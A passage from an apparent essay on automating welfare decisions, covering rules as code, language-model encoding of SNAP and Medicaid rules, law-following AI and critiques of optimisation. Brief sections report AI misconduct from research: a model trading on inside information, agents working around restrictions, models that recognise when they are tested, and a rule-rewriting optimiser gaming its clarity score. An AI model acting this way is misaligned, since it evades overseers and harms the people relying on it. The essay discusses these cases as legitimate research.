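The unemployment benefit in the earlier example could rest on a provision like this one, which is also invented:

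> (1) A recipient's payment for a fortnight is $800, less 50 cents for each dollar above $150 that the recipient earned in that fortnight.
>
> (2) The payment is not reduced for the fortnight in which a recipient starts a job after six months out of work.
>
> (3) If a recipient reports earnings late, the payment is $800 less 50 cents for every dollar earned.

The encoder starts by listing the facts that the provision depends on. They are the recipient's earnings in the fortnight, the dates on which her last job ended and her new one began, and whether she reported on time. Her annual income is not on the list. The encoder then writes the general rule and attaches the exceptions to it:

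```
payment = $800 - 50% of (earnings above $150)            (1)
  exception, if new job after six months out of work:
      payment = $800                                     (2)
  exception, if earnings reported late:
      payment = $800 - 50% of earnings                   (3)
```

A woman who earned $650 and meets neither exception is due $550. If she had just started a job after seven months without one, she is due $800. If she also reported her earnings late, subsection (2) gives her $800 and subsection (3) gives her $475, and nothing in the text determines which prevails. A Catala program would stop here. In many other languages, the answer would depend on which exception the programmer wrote first, and the conflict might go unnoticed.

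Software can search for such conflicts. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that runs a Catala program on one set of facts, records which conditions were true, and looks for facts that would make the program take a different path. The paper's example is a rule that has one exception for low-income households and another for large households, but doesn't specify how to treat a household that is both.

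Other ambiguities are harder to detect because the program runs without error whichever meaning the encoder picks. Suppose the woman did all her work in one fortnight, but her employer paid her $325 in that fortnight and $325 in the next. If "earned" refers to when she did the work, she loses $250 of benefit in total. If it refers to when she was paid, she loses $175, because the $150 allowance applies in both fortnights.

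"Six months" is also unclear. A person whose last job ended on 31 August and who starts another on 28 February has been out of work for 181 days, which may or may not count as six months. Merigoux and colleagues had the same problem with "2 years" in section 121. A regulation required them to treat a year as 365 days, so they wrote 730 days, but encoders often have no such regulation. "Out of work" also has open texture, and a rule for counting days would not settle whether one afternoon of paid babysitting interrupts the period.

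An encoder can also go wrong by following the words too closely. For a recipient who earned $2,000, the formula in subsection (1) gives a payment of minus $125, which a literal program might record as a debt. A lawyer would read the provision as stopping at zero. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that people once saw coding the law as largely literal translation, and that researchers now question this view and are trying other methods of interpretation.

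Some programming languages let the encoder leave a question open. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes one called s(LAW), which represents ambiguity and discretion by producing several answers, each depending on a particular reading. Getting several answers would be a good reason to pass the file to an official, since the agency can pay only one amount.

The program also needs accurate data. If an agency entered averaged annual income as the woman's fortnightly earnings, even a perfect encoding of the statute would calculate the wrong payment. The substitution is easier to spot because the code requires earnings for a particular fortnight, but the code can't supply the missing payslips.

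### Whether encoders agree

If a statute contains an algorithm, competent people should extract much the same one from it. Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley tested this in late 2020 with three legally trained research assistants, who encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, each worked alone on the exceptions that allow people to use a work for purposes such as research or news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, then separately encoded the provisions on what copyright covers and how people infringe it.

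*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) compares those results with a later experiment on almost the same provisions. Eight students at a university in Dhaka, Bangladesh, formed two groups of four and learned a method that prescribes how to name terms and structure rules. They encoded some sections independently and others while researchers monitored them.

Both research teams measured how many terms and rules the encodings had in common, first as the participants wrote them and then with superficial differences such as spelling and word order removed.

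| Conditions | Shared terms, as written | Shared terms, after clean-up | Shared rules, as written | Shared rules, after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, working alone | 4.3% | 39.6% | 0% | 16.9% |
| 2020, after agreeing on key terms | 57.6% | 84.9% | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| 2025, working independently | 46.8% | 58.2% | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| 2025, with monitoring | 88.9% | 97.5% | 86.7% | 97.3% |

The zero in the first row exaggerates the disagreement. One encoder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, and both versions always give the same answer. The percentages measure how similar the encodings look, which is a poor guide to how often they would decide a case differently. But some of the differences were legal. One assistant treated "research or study" as a single condition, although an Australian court had considered the two words separately.

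Agreement on rules fell to 37.5% when the same groups worked independently on other sections, so the researchers' help may explain much of the higher agreement in monitored work. Both experiments were also very small, and the participants encoded different provisions under each condition. A supporter of rules as code could fairly add that a government needs only one official encoding, which a trained team with shared conventions can produce, although that team could still agree on a wrong reading.

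*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people translate law into code correctly. Fifteen teams were asked to build a tool that tells people whether bankruptcy would cancel their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to work from a short excerpt of the US Bankruptcy Code, which covered debts from fraud, family support debts such as alimony, and certain student debts.

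Courts agree that these are separate categories and that each debt needs its own assessment. Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from each type of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought that people could escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. The law students understood the statute better, but their code often didn't reflect this. One of them drew a flowchart that ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud, so the user would learn nothing about their student loans.

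The excerpt also contained the deliberately vague phrase "undue hardship". Bankruptcy can cancel a student debt if repaying it would cause such hardship, and courts use two competing tests to decide whether it would. Five of the six mixed teams adopted a stricter standard than the courts do, because firm limits were easier to code. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. They chose this proxy without any pressure from a savings target.

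Escher and colleagues caution against applying their results to projects with large budgets and long timelines. A benefits agency would have experienced staff and months of testing. The participants' confidence is still a warning, since 15 of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the six law students, were willing to let court clerks use their tools to decide real cases.

### Encoding benefit rules with language models

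Careful encoding is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15% of section 121. Language models could speed up the work, and researchers at Georgetown University tested this on seven states' rules for SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

The Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes four experiments. The researchers first asked the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini and the model GPT-4o about eligibility. They then gave GPT-4o the relevant policy document to guide its answers. In the third experiment they asked for eligibility rules in a fixed template, with and without policy documents, and in the fourth they asked for working software. They ran the first tests between June and September 2024, during a challenge that led to demonstrations by twelve teams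 from the United States and Canada.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that the chatbots gave mixed results and often presented wrong information confidently. The models extracted rules better when given a well-designed template and relevant passages from the policy documents. They converted policy into code more accurately when the prompt was detailed and the logic was simple. The researchers concluded that people must review the output, and that accuracy and equity should outweigh efficiency when so much is at stake for applicants.

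Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these experiments probably understate how well a current one would handle long provisions and scattered exceptions. But even a better model can't find an answer that the text doesn't contain. It might find a court decision on what "earned" means, but if there is none, it has to choose a meaning or report the ambiguity.

Faster encoding could help reveal those choices. An agency could have several models encode the same provision separately, run all the versions on thousands of invented cases, and send a lawyer every case where the answers differ. Models with similar training may make the same mistake, so agreement would not prove that the code was right. People could still inspect and test the finished program before it affected anyone, and it would give identical files the same result. This is a more modest use of AI than having a model interpret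 the statute in each case.

### Whether the programmer's reading becomes the law

Critics object that the programmer's reading of a statute becomes the law in practice. An agency pays whatever its program calculates, and few people appeal. If a programmer replaces a test of "hardship" with the poverty line, people above that line lose a chance to qualify that the legislature gave them, and no legislator has voted on the change. Calling the code "official" could make this worse by giving staff another reason to trust it.

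Supporters reply that agency software already contains someone's interpretation of the law, usually hidden from the public. France calculated its income tax with about 80,000 lines of code in an in-house language that only a handful of experts could audit. If the code is published, outsiders can at least challenge that interpretation. When Merigoux and colleagues encoded the French family benefits from the legislation, they found a bug in the official implementation.

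It is less clear how many people could find such errors. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 law students with no programming experience a short introduction to section 121 and a piece of Catala code in which they had deliberately reversed an inequality sign. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but five of those seven had missed the error. The researchers still found the result encouraging after a two-hour session.

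Publishing the code would work better if agencies also released worked examples in plain language. A welfare adviser may not be able to read the code for subsection (3), but can easily dispute an example in which a woman who starts work after seven months and reports late receives $475. Individual decisions should also come with a plain-language explanation of which rules and facts produced the amount, like the explanations the nationality program gave in 1983.

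The code's legal status also matters. If the statute prevails whenever it conflicts with the code, a tribunal can reject the encoded reading, and the agency can then correct the code for everyone at once, including people who never appealed. The code would then have roughly the same standing as an agency's policy manual, which staff follow until someone successfully challenges it. If the legislature enacts the code itself, the programmer's choices become law, and legislators would have to examine them as closely as they examine the text.

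## The case for AI systems that read and follow the law

Rules as code requires people to translate a statute into code before a computer can apply it, whereas capable language models can work from the statute itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier legal scholars mostly assumed computers could not interpret ordinary legal language, so programmers would have to hard-code a few rules in advance. Models can now read statutes and court decisions, look up amendments and reason about how a provision applies to a set of facts. Supporters of law-following AI would give models the law as it stands and design them to obey it.

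In a benefits agency, a model that reads the law could notice problems that a payment calculator would miss. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to average each recipient's annual income, as in Robodebt, and send a debt notice to anyone who doesn't answer a letter. A program that encodes the benefit formula perfectly would still accept the averaged figures. An agent that had read the statute could work out that the benefit depends on earnings in a particular fortnight and that the files contain no evidence of those earnings. It should then refuse to send the notices and either ask for payslips or pass the files to an official.

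### Legal alignment and law-following AI

In AI research, "alignment" is the problem of deciding what a system should do and making it act accordingly. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) made an early case for using the law to solve this problem. Like legislators and people who draft contracts, AI designers can't foresee every situation their instructions will have to cover, and legal systems have long experience of dealing with that difficulty.

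*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys the research on this idea. Some of it aims to make a system obey the legal rules that would bind a person doing the same job. Other work uses methods of legal interpretation to guide a system when its instructions are ambiguous. Researchers also use legal structures, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty to a beneficiary, to define a system's authority and when it must ask for clarification.

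Kolt and colleagues base their case for legal alignment mainly on legitimacy. AI companies write most of the rules their models follow, with little public input, whereas in a democracy elected legislators make the law and courts settle disputes about it. A legally aligned system in a government agency would follow the rules specific to its role and give legally valid reasons for its decisions. Its designers would still have to choose which areas of law to include, which method of interpretation to use and how certain compliance must be. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound", meaning that a system needs it but may need other constraints as well.

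O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with future agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. They want such an agent to carry out its employer's instructions but refuse to break the law. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only when breaking it would do its employer more harm than good. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, notes that the proposal builds on ordinary agency law, which assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves.

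O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest in government, where AI agents might decide who is eligible for benefits. Some human officials refuse unlawful orders, and those who break the law risk lawsuits and prosecution. An AI agent has no fear of being sued or prosecuted. In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by secretly stopping his medicine, which permanently damages his sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the state is immune and the medical staff were deceived.

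They would therefore require an agency to show that an agent follows the law before giving it such powers. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that the agent should obey the law even when someone tells it not to.

It is less clear which laws the agent would have to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law, and accept that perfect obedience to every law may be too much to ask. That priority suits the dangers that worry them most, such as an elected leader using AI agents to seize power. But unlawful benefit decisions often have more ordinary causes, such as using the wrong definition of income or sending a notice too early. An agent that followed only the prioritized laws could make many of these mistakes, so a benefits agency would need one that also follows the benefit statute, including its rules on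 evidence and procedure.

### Whose reading the system should follow

The invented benefit statute above lets a recipient keep the full $800 in the fortnight she starts a job after six months "out of work". Suppose the agency's manual says any paid work interrupts the six months, but a court has held, under a similar statute, that trivial work does not. The model, interpreting the text without relying on either, would ignore any work lasting less than a full day. A woman who babysat for one afternoon three months before starting her new job, and earned $650 in her first fortnight there, would be due $550 under the manual and $800 under the court's or the model's interpretation.

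O'Keefe and colleagues examine several ways to settle disagreements about what the law requires, but don't choose one. A model that relied on its own judgement might reach conclusions that few lawyers would accept, and an agency could apply them to thousands of people before anyone objected. Predicting how a court would rule would tie the model to an institution with the authority to decide. But the model would have to predict the court's view of the law, because if it predicted only who would win, it could count on hiding evidence or bribing a judge.

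In benefit cases, the model's predictions must also not depend on whether recipients are likely to appeal, because most never do. A system that predicted which decisions would stand in practice could have approved nearly all of Robodebt's errors. The model should instead predict what a court would decide if the case reached it, although there may be few past rulings on some points.

The agency's own reading has the advantage that officials already follow it and the public can often look it up. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring AI agents to reject some of these interpretations would intrude on that power. But an agent bound by every official interpretation offers little protection against the agency. A manager who wanted to average incomes would need only a memo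 saying the statute allows it.

A sensible arrangement would put binding court decisions first and the agency's published interpretation second, and use the model's own reading mainly to flag problems. If the model found that the manual conflicted with a court decision or with clear wording in the statute, it would hold back any decision that took money from someone and refer the question to lawyers outside the programme. The referral would need some binding effect, because officials can ignore a model's legal objections as easily as some ignored their lawyers' advice on Robodebt.

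The prevailing reading of a law may apply to every case at once. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country, and suggest that panels of three randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first. Kolt and colleagues describe a different risk, that AI systems will help write the law that AI systems then follow. An agency could create this risk without legislation by having one model draft its manual and another apply it.

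### Measuring disagreement about a rule

Models that read the same words can reach different answers. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens and tried to reduce it. Instead of statutes, they used 56 principles from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic had published to guide its model Claude, and rewrote each one as a command, such as to minimize assumptions about the user.

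Five openly available language models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, then read real chatbot conversations and judged whether each reply complied with a given rule. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and rises as they split more evenly. For yes-or-no answers, the formula is:

disagreement = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges who answer yes. If all five agree, the score is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The score for a rule is the average over all conversations.

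For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, about a rule that replies must clearly recognize a right to equality and fair treatment. This is partly because the rule leaves unclear whether it applies to a conversation about, say, a cake recipe. Statutes usually define their scope more carefully, so these rates are not estimates of how often models would disagree about a benefit claim.

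### Prompts based on legal canons

Judges use maxims called canons to choose between possible readings of a text. He and colleagues wrote 12 prompts based on this practice. A "narrow" prompt told the models to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and a "broad" one told them to ask what the rule's designer wanted to achieve. The other ten came from canons in *Reading Law*, a 2012 book by the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. Under "negative implication", for example, a list excludes anything it doesn't mention. "Surplus meaning" requires every word to add something, and "harmonization" requires the parts of a rule to fit together.

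The researchers gave all five models the same prompt and repeated the test on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

| Rule | No canon | Most helpful canon | Least helpful canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 |
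| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 |
| Minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad, harmonization) | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonization) | 0.57 |

The best prompt reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third, but no prompt was best for every rule, and a few slightly increased disagreement. Some also created disagreement in conversations where the models had previously agreed. When He and colleagues weighed this new disagreement against the improvement elsewhere, only one of the 12 prompts helped with the rule on humanity's benefit.

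Agreement among models also doesn't show that their answer is correct. Suppose a benefit statute excuses late reports "in cases such as illness or bereavement", and a recipient reports late because of a flood. A model that applied negative implication mechanically would refuse to excuse her, although "such as" shows that the list only gives examples. Five models given the same prompt might all make that mistake.

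The choice of prompt can therefore determine who gets paid. In the babysitting case, an afternoon of paid work counts as work under a narrow reading but may be disregarded under a broad one, because the rule exists to help people back into jobs. He and colleagues found that all five models leaned towards broad readings on average when the prompt gave no interpretive canon, so leaving the method out is not neutral. Some legislatures have already chosen a method. Australia's Acts Interpretation Act, for instance, requires readers to prefer the interpretation that best achieves a statute's purpose. An agency there should not choose a narrower prompt for the sake of more consistent decisions or larger savings.

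### Rewriting rules to reduce disagreement

He and colleagues also tried to make the rules clearer, as an agency might clarify a vague statute through regulations. In this experiment, a single model applied each rule under each of the 12 canons to simulate 12 readers. The researchers again chose the five rules on which these readers disagreed most.

In the simpler version, a smaller model received a rule and three conversations on which the readers had disagreed, and wrote ten possible revisions of the rule. The judging model applied each revision under every canon, and the program kept the revision with the lowest average disagreement. The program repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping when a round improved the score by less than 0.01.

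In the other version, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average disagreement) + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording

They then tested the revisions on 5,000 conversations that they had not used to write them. The model trained on all five rules together produced these results:

| Original duty, in brief | Revised duty, in brief | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
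|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect people's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
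| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked whether the revisions had substantially changed the rules' meaning. For each of the five revisions in the table, a majority thought it had not. The simpler method, which had no reward for staying close to the original, passed this test for only one rule. It turned the duty to minimize long-term risks for humanity into a duty to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Whether a reply contains a song is easy to agree on, so the clarity score improved even though the rule no longer served its purpose, an example of Goodhart's law.

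A lawyer might also object to the successful revisions. The first three replace a duty to do something with a duty not to do the opposite, which is easier to check but much less demanding. If a statute requires an agency to help applicants obtain evidence, guidance that only forbids staff to obstruct them removes most of the duty. The seven reviewers mostly accepted changes of this kind, so an agency would need lawyers to look for them.

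An agency can't rewrite a statute, but it could find passages that need attention by checking where AI models disagree about their meaning. Before the legislature votes on a bill, drafters could have several models interpret it under different canons of construction, then clarify the provisions where the readings differ. Once the law is in force, the agency could send any claim on which the models disagree to an official, although this wouldn't catch mistakes that all the models share.

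### How well models apply statutes to facts

This case assumes that a model can apply a clear rule correctly, which was not true a few years ago. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced a test called SARA in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. Each problem describes a taxpayer in a few sentences and asks whether a provision of the US tax code applies or how much tax the person owes. The language models they tried did poorly. They also wrote a program designed to solve every problem, using Prolog, the language of the British nationality project.

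The same researchers repeated the test with GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023). GPT-3 beat the earlier results but still made clear errors. Its knowledge of the real tax code was imperfect, and it did badly on simple questions about statutes the researchers had invented. Invented statutes are a good test for benefits work because rates and conditions change often, and a model has to apply the current text instead of an older version from its training data.

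Models have improved greatly since then. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no grade above a B when researchers tested it on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Newer models have since surpassed both GPT-5 and o3. GPT-3's failures are therefore poor evidence against using a current model, as are the mixed answers that chatbots gave Georgetown's researchers about SNAP and Medicaid in 2024.

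A model that scores well on general legal tests may still do poorly in a benefits office. The workshop proceedings list several checks for such tests, including whether the questions resemble real cases, whether the answers have leaked into training data and whether developers can game the test. Law also varies by jurisdiction, so a good result on American tax problems is only indirect evidence of how a model will handle Australian pension cases. An agency would learn more by testing the model on the agency's own past cases, after independent reviewers had corrected the mistakes in them.

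### Missing evidence, disputed facts and pressure from the agency

A SARA problem supplies the facts. Solving every one would show that a model can reach a legal result from given facts, but not that it can detect a missing payslip or avoid treating an unanswered letter as evidence of earnings. Testers could check this by removing a crucial document from a case the model had answered correctly. The model should then ask for the document or decline to find a debt.

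Facts can also be in dispute. An employer's records may show that a woman earned $650 in a fortnight, while she says the employer recorded two shifts she never worked. Even a model that understands the benefit formula well can't use it to resolve that disagreement. Somebody has to obtain the roster, hear both accounts and decide which is more believable. Reported accuracy on past files can hide this problem, because officials may have written down only the version of the facts they accepted.

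The effect of pressure from the agency is even harder to test. Kolt and colleagues observe that most evaluations measure how well a model performs legal tasks, and few measure whether it obeys the law while doing something else. A model can perform legal tasks well and still break the law. Kolt and colleagues cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues (2024) in which a model acting as a stock trader traded on inside information. In 2026, developers reported that AI agents had sometimes worked around restrictions when they should have stopped.

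An agency could test for this by running the same files twice, once with a savings target in the model's instructions and once without. The target might legitimately affect which files the model opens first, but it should not change any finding about what a person earned or owes. Independent testers should choose the files, since an agency that expects savings has a reason to choose easy ones. Some models can recognize when they are being tested, as Kolt and colleagues note, so the agency would need to keep checking a random sample of real decisions after launch.

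The model's explanations would be of some help with those checks. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of how it reached its answer, but people can still check the evidence it cites. If a statement of reasons cites a payslip to show that a woman earned $650 in the fortnight ending 14 March, she and a tribunal can look at the payslip.

### The letter of the law and its purpose

Kolt and colleagues accept that a system could comply with the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose a statute requires an agency to let benefit recipients respond before it stops their payments. An AI agent with a savings target might send a long, confusing letter on the last working day before a holiday and allow the shortest legal time for a reply. Each step might be lawful by itself, but many people entitled to benefits would lose them. A capable agent could find such gaps in the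 rules faster than officials could close them.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct from people who merely want to avoid punishment. Kolt and colleagues suggest designing AI systems to behave like the first group. They also point to the professional rules that forbid lawyers to make frivolous claims, which could be adapted for AI. These ideas describe the right behaviour fairly well, but developers still need a way to train it, and testers need a way to recognize it. If developers reward a model for passing legal compliance tests, it may learn to break the law in ways that the tests don't detect.

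Telling the model to follow the statute's purpose also leaves room for abuse, because benefit statutes usually have more than one purpose. They support people who need money and protect public funds from people who don't qualify. A model that favoured the second purpose could justify nearly any decision that reduced spending. The purpose should help the model choose between plausible readings of the text, but should not replace a condition the legislature has stated clearly.

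A system that follows the law strictly can cause trouble too. Participants in O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop discussed how people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Legislators often write penalties on the assumption that officials will apply them only in serious cases. Under the invented statute, the penalty for a late report is loss of the $150 allowance. An overworked office might overlook a report that arrived an hour late, but an AI system could catch every one. If the statute lets officials waive the penalty, a law-following system has to preserve a real opportunity for them to do so. Without that power, the leniency had no legal basis, and automation would end it unless the legislature changed the law.

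The most basic objection is that a system that obeys the law will also obey unjust laws. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, but they are less sure about a tax law that burdens a minority with little political power. A system that chose which laws to obey would undermine the equal application of the law, and its choices would come from an unelected developer. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights as a possible limit. That might stop the worst abuses, but it would leave many harsh benefit rules in place, and an obedient system would apply them without the hesitation that sometimes leads an official to question a rule.

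## The case against turning legal duties into objectives

An error rate, a statute written as code and an instruction to obey the law each give a system a result to achieve. Critics object that a legal duty requires an agency to give each person a particular way of deciding her case, as well as the right answer.

### Duties owed to one person

An error rate combines results for many people. If an agency raises 950 correct debts and 50 mistaken ones, it can tell the finance ministry that 95% of its debts are correct. But it must still cancel the debt of each person it charged by mistake, however well it treated everyone else.

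In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between treating rights as a goal, which means minimizing the total number of violations, and treating them as constraints on how anyone may pursue a goal. Suppose that cancelling the hearings of 100 people accused of fraud would lead to 40 wrongful findings but free enough staff to prevent 300 other errors. An agency that only minimized errors would cancel the hearings, but it may not do so if the statute gives each accused person a right to respond.

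A duty also covers how an agency reaches a decision. In the café example, suppose the agency had no payslip, guessed that the woman owed $250 and happened to be right. A metric that compared debts with true overpayments would count this as a success, but a court could quash the decision because the agency had no evidence for it.

Defenders of objectives can reply that designers could make the procedure a strict condition in the specification, such as raising no debt without a payslip. This works for steps that leave a record. Software can check that a letter went out and that 21 days passed, but checking that somebody considered the reply is much harder.

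### Open texture

Some duties are hard to specify because the legislature has not finished deciding what they require. Hart's example of open texture was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers an ordinary car, but perhaps not a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two reasons why such doubts are unavoidable. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided how their aims apply to unforeseen cases. They may have decided that quiet matters more than motorists' convenience without comparing quiet with children's enjoyment of toy cars.

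The second reason is more serious for anyone who wants to optimize for a statute's purpose. The designer needs to know how much each aim counts in the case at hand, and the legislature may never have decided that.

Many benefit systems pay a couple less than two single people, so officials have to decide who is living together as a couple. In Australia, the Social Security Act 1991 requires officials to consider all the circumstances, including the pair's finances, household, social life, sexual relationship (if any) and commitment to each other. Suppose a woman has separated from her husband but can't afford to move out. She sleeps in the spare room, they split the rent and look after their son together, and their friends know the marriage is over. Data matching would find a shared address, a joint lease and a child. Even with all the facts, two careful officials might disagree, because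 the statute lists what to consider without assigning weights.

The term "reasonable excuse" can be even more open. A form might list illness, a funeral and a cancelled train as excuses for missing an appointment, but it probably won't list a violent former partner waiting outside the office. An "other" box helps only if somebody reads the explanation and can act on it.

A current language model could recognize a serious reason that nobody had listed, which is an advantage over the form-based systems that most of the critics had in mind. But where careful officials would disagree, the model would have to make a choice that the legislature left to officials and tribunals, and it might make the same choice in thousands of similar cases. A tribunal can hear from the person affected before it decides. Hart objected to fixing the meaning of open words in advance because doing so decides future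 cases before anyone knows what they involve.

The objection has limits, because Hart also thought that rules have a core of clear cases. A program could decide those cases if the agency can tell them from the doubtful ones.

### The rule against fettering discretion

In common-law systems, the rule against fettering bars agencies from replacing discretion with a rigid rule, but it leaves them some room for general policies. The leading English decision is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (House of Lords, 1970). The Board could make grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each.

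The company lost. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications might develop a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

An agency may automate a policy and refuse nearly everyone under it, but applicants must be able to put a new argument to somebody who can make an exception. Testers could check this by submitting fictitious applications with unusual and compelling circumstances. If none of them changed the outcome, the agency would in practice have replaced its discretion with a fixed rule.

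The rule against fettering applies only where an official has discretion. An official who makes a sympathetic exception to a fixed payment formula breaks the law.

### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

Automation changes who makes these judgements. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described "street-level bureaucrats", such as caseworkers and police officers, who deal with the public directly and have substantial discretion. They have too many cases, too little time and rules that leave gaps. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, 2002).

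Bovens and Zouridis traced how computers changed this kind of work in the Dutch student grants agency. Officials there once knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also decided that a woman needed a smaller grant than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

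The agency began to install computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Each step it automated had to follow a standard form, which left officials less to decide. Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a "screen-level" bureaucracy, in which officials enter data into fixed templates and decision trees. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software decides most cases, and its designers make the important choices. Bovens and Zouridis thought this had almost perfected the implementation of the law, but they worried about the designers' power and about fairness in difficult cases.

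*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers were deciding 77% of Dutch child benefit applications by 2014. It describes system builders as the new street-level bureaucrats, "although they never see an individual case". Managers mostly check how many decisions are made, and legislators sometimes adapt the law to suit the software. The tax authority's computers decide about 90% of returns, and other agencies use the resulting income figures for means-tested schemes, so one mistake can affect several benefits.

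Discretion sometimes stays with front-line staff instead of moving to the designers. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that these staff kept some freedom of interpretation, but that the technology hid it. An official who can't change the program's answer may still be able to choose how to enter the facts.

American administrative law has one set of safeguards for making general rules, such as public consultation, and another for protecting people's rights in individual cases, such as notice and a hearing. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that a programmer who mistranslates a rule into code changes policy and decides cases at the same time, often without either set of safeguards. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007.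 She recommended audit trails and public testing, and advised agencies not to automate decisions that call for individual discretion.

Terry Carney's *The Automated Welfare State* adds that automation can exclude or undervalue unusual cases, complexity and discretion. Arkansas introduced an app to verify the work of Medicaid-funded carers. The app tracked carers' locations and registered a breach when they ran an errand or accompanied a disabled person off the property. Location was a proxy for care, and it worked worst for people whose care included going out. Arkansas could have avoided much of the trouble by adopting exemptions that Virginia used. In Ontario, welfare caseworkers used complicated workarounds to regain much of the discretion that rigid software had taken away.

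### Seven objections to predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. In 387 articles, reports and web pages, they found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They identified seven flaws that they think developers can't easily fix.

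| Flaw | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target-construct mismatch | The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters | Courts are concerned about crime, but the data show arrests |
| Intervention versus prediction | A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail for people likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely |
| Goodhart's law | People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys gave patients less reason to look after their own |
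| Lack of contestability | Proper explanations and appeals use up the promised savings | None of the eight systems seemed to offer a satisfactory way to challenge decisions |
| Distribution shift | The training data come from a different population | Some areas with a risk tool had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data |
| Limits to prediction | Individual lives are hard to predict | A model with two variables nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
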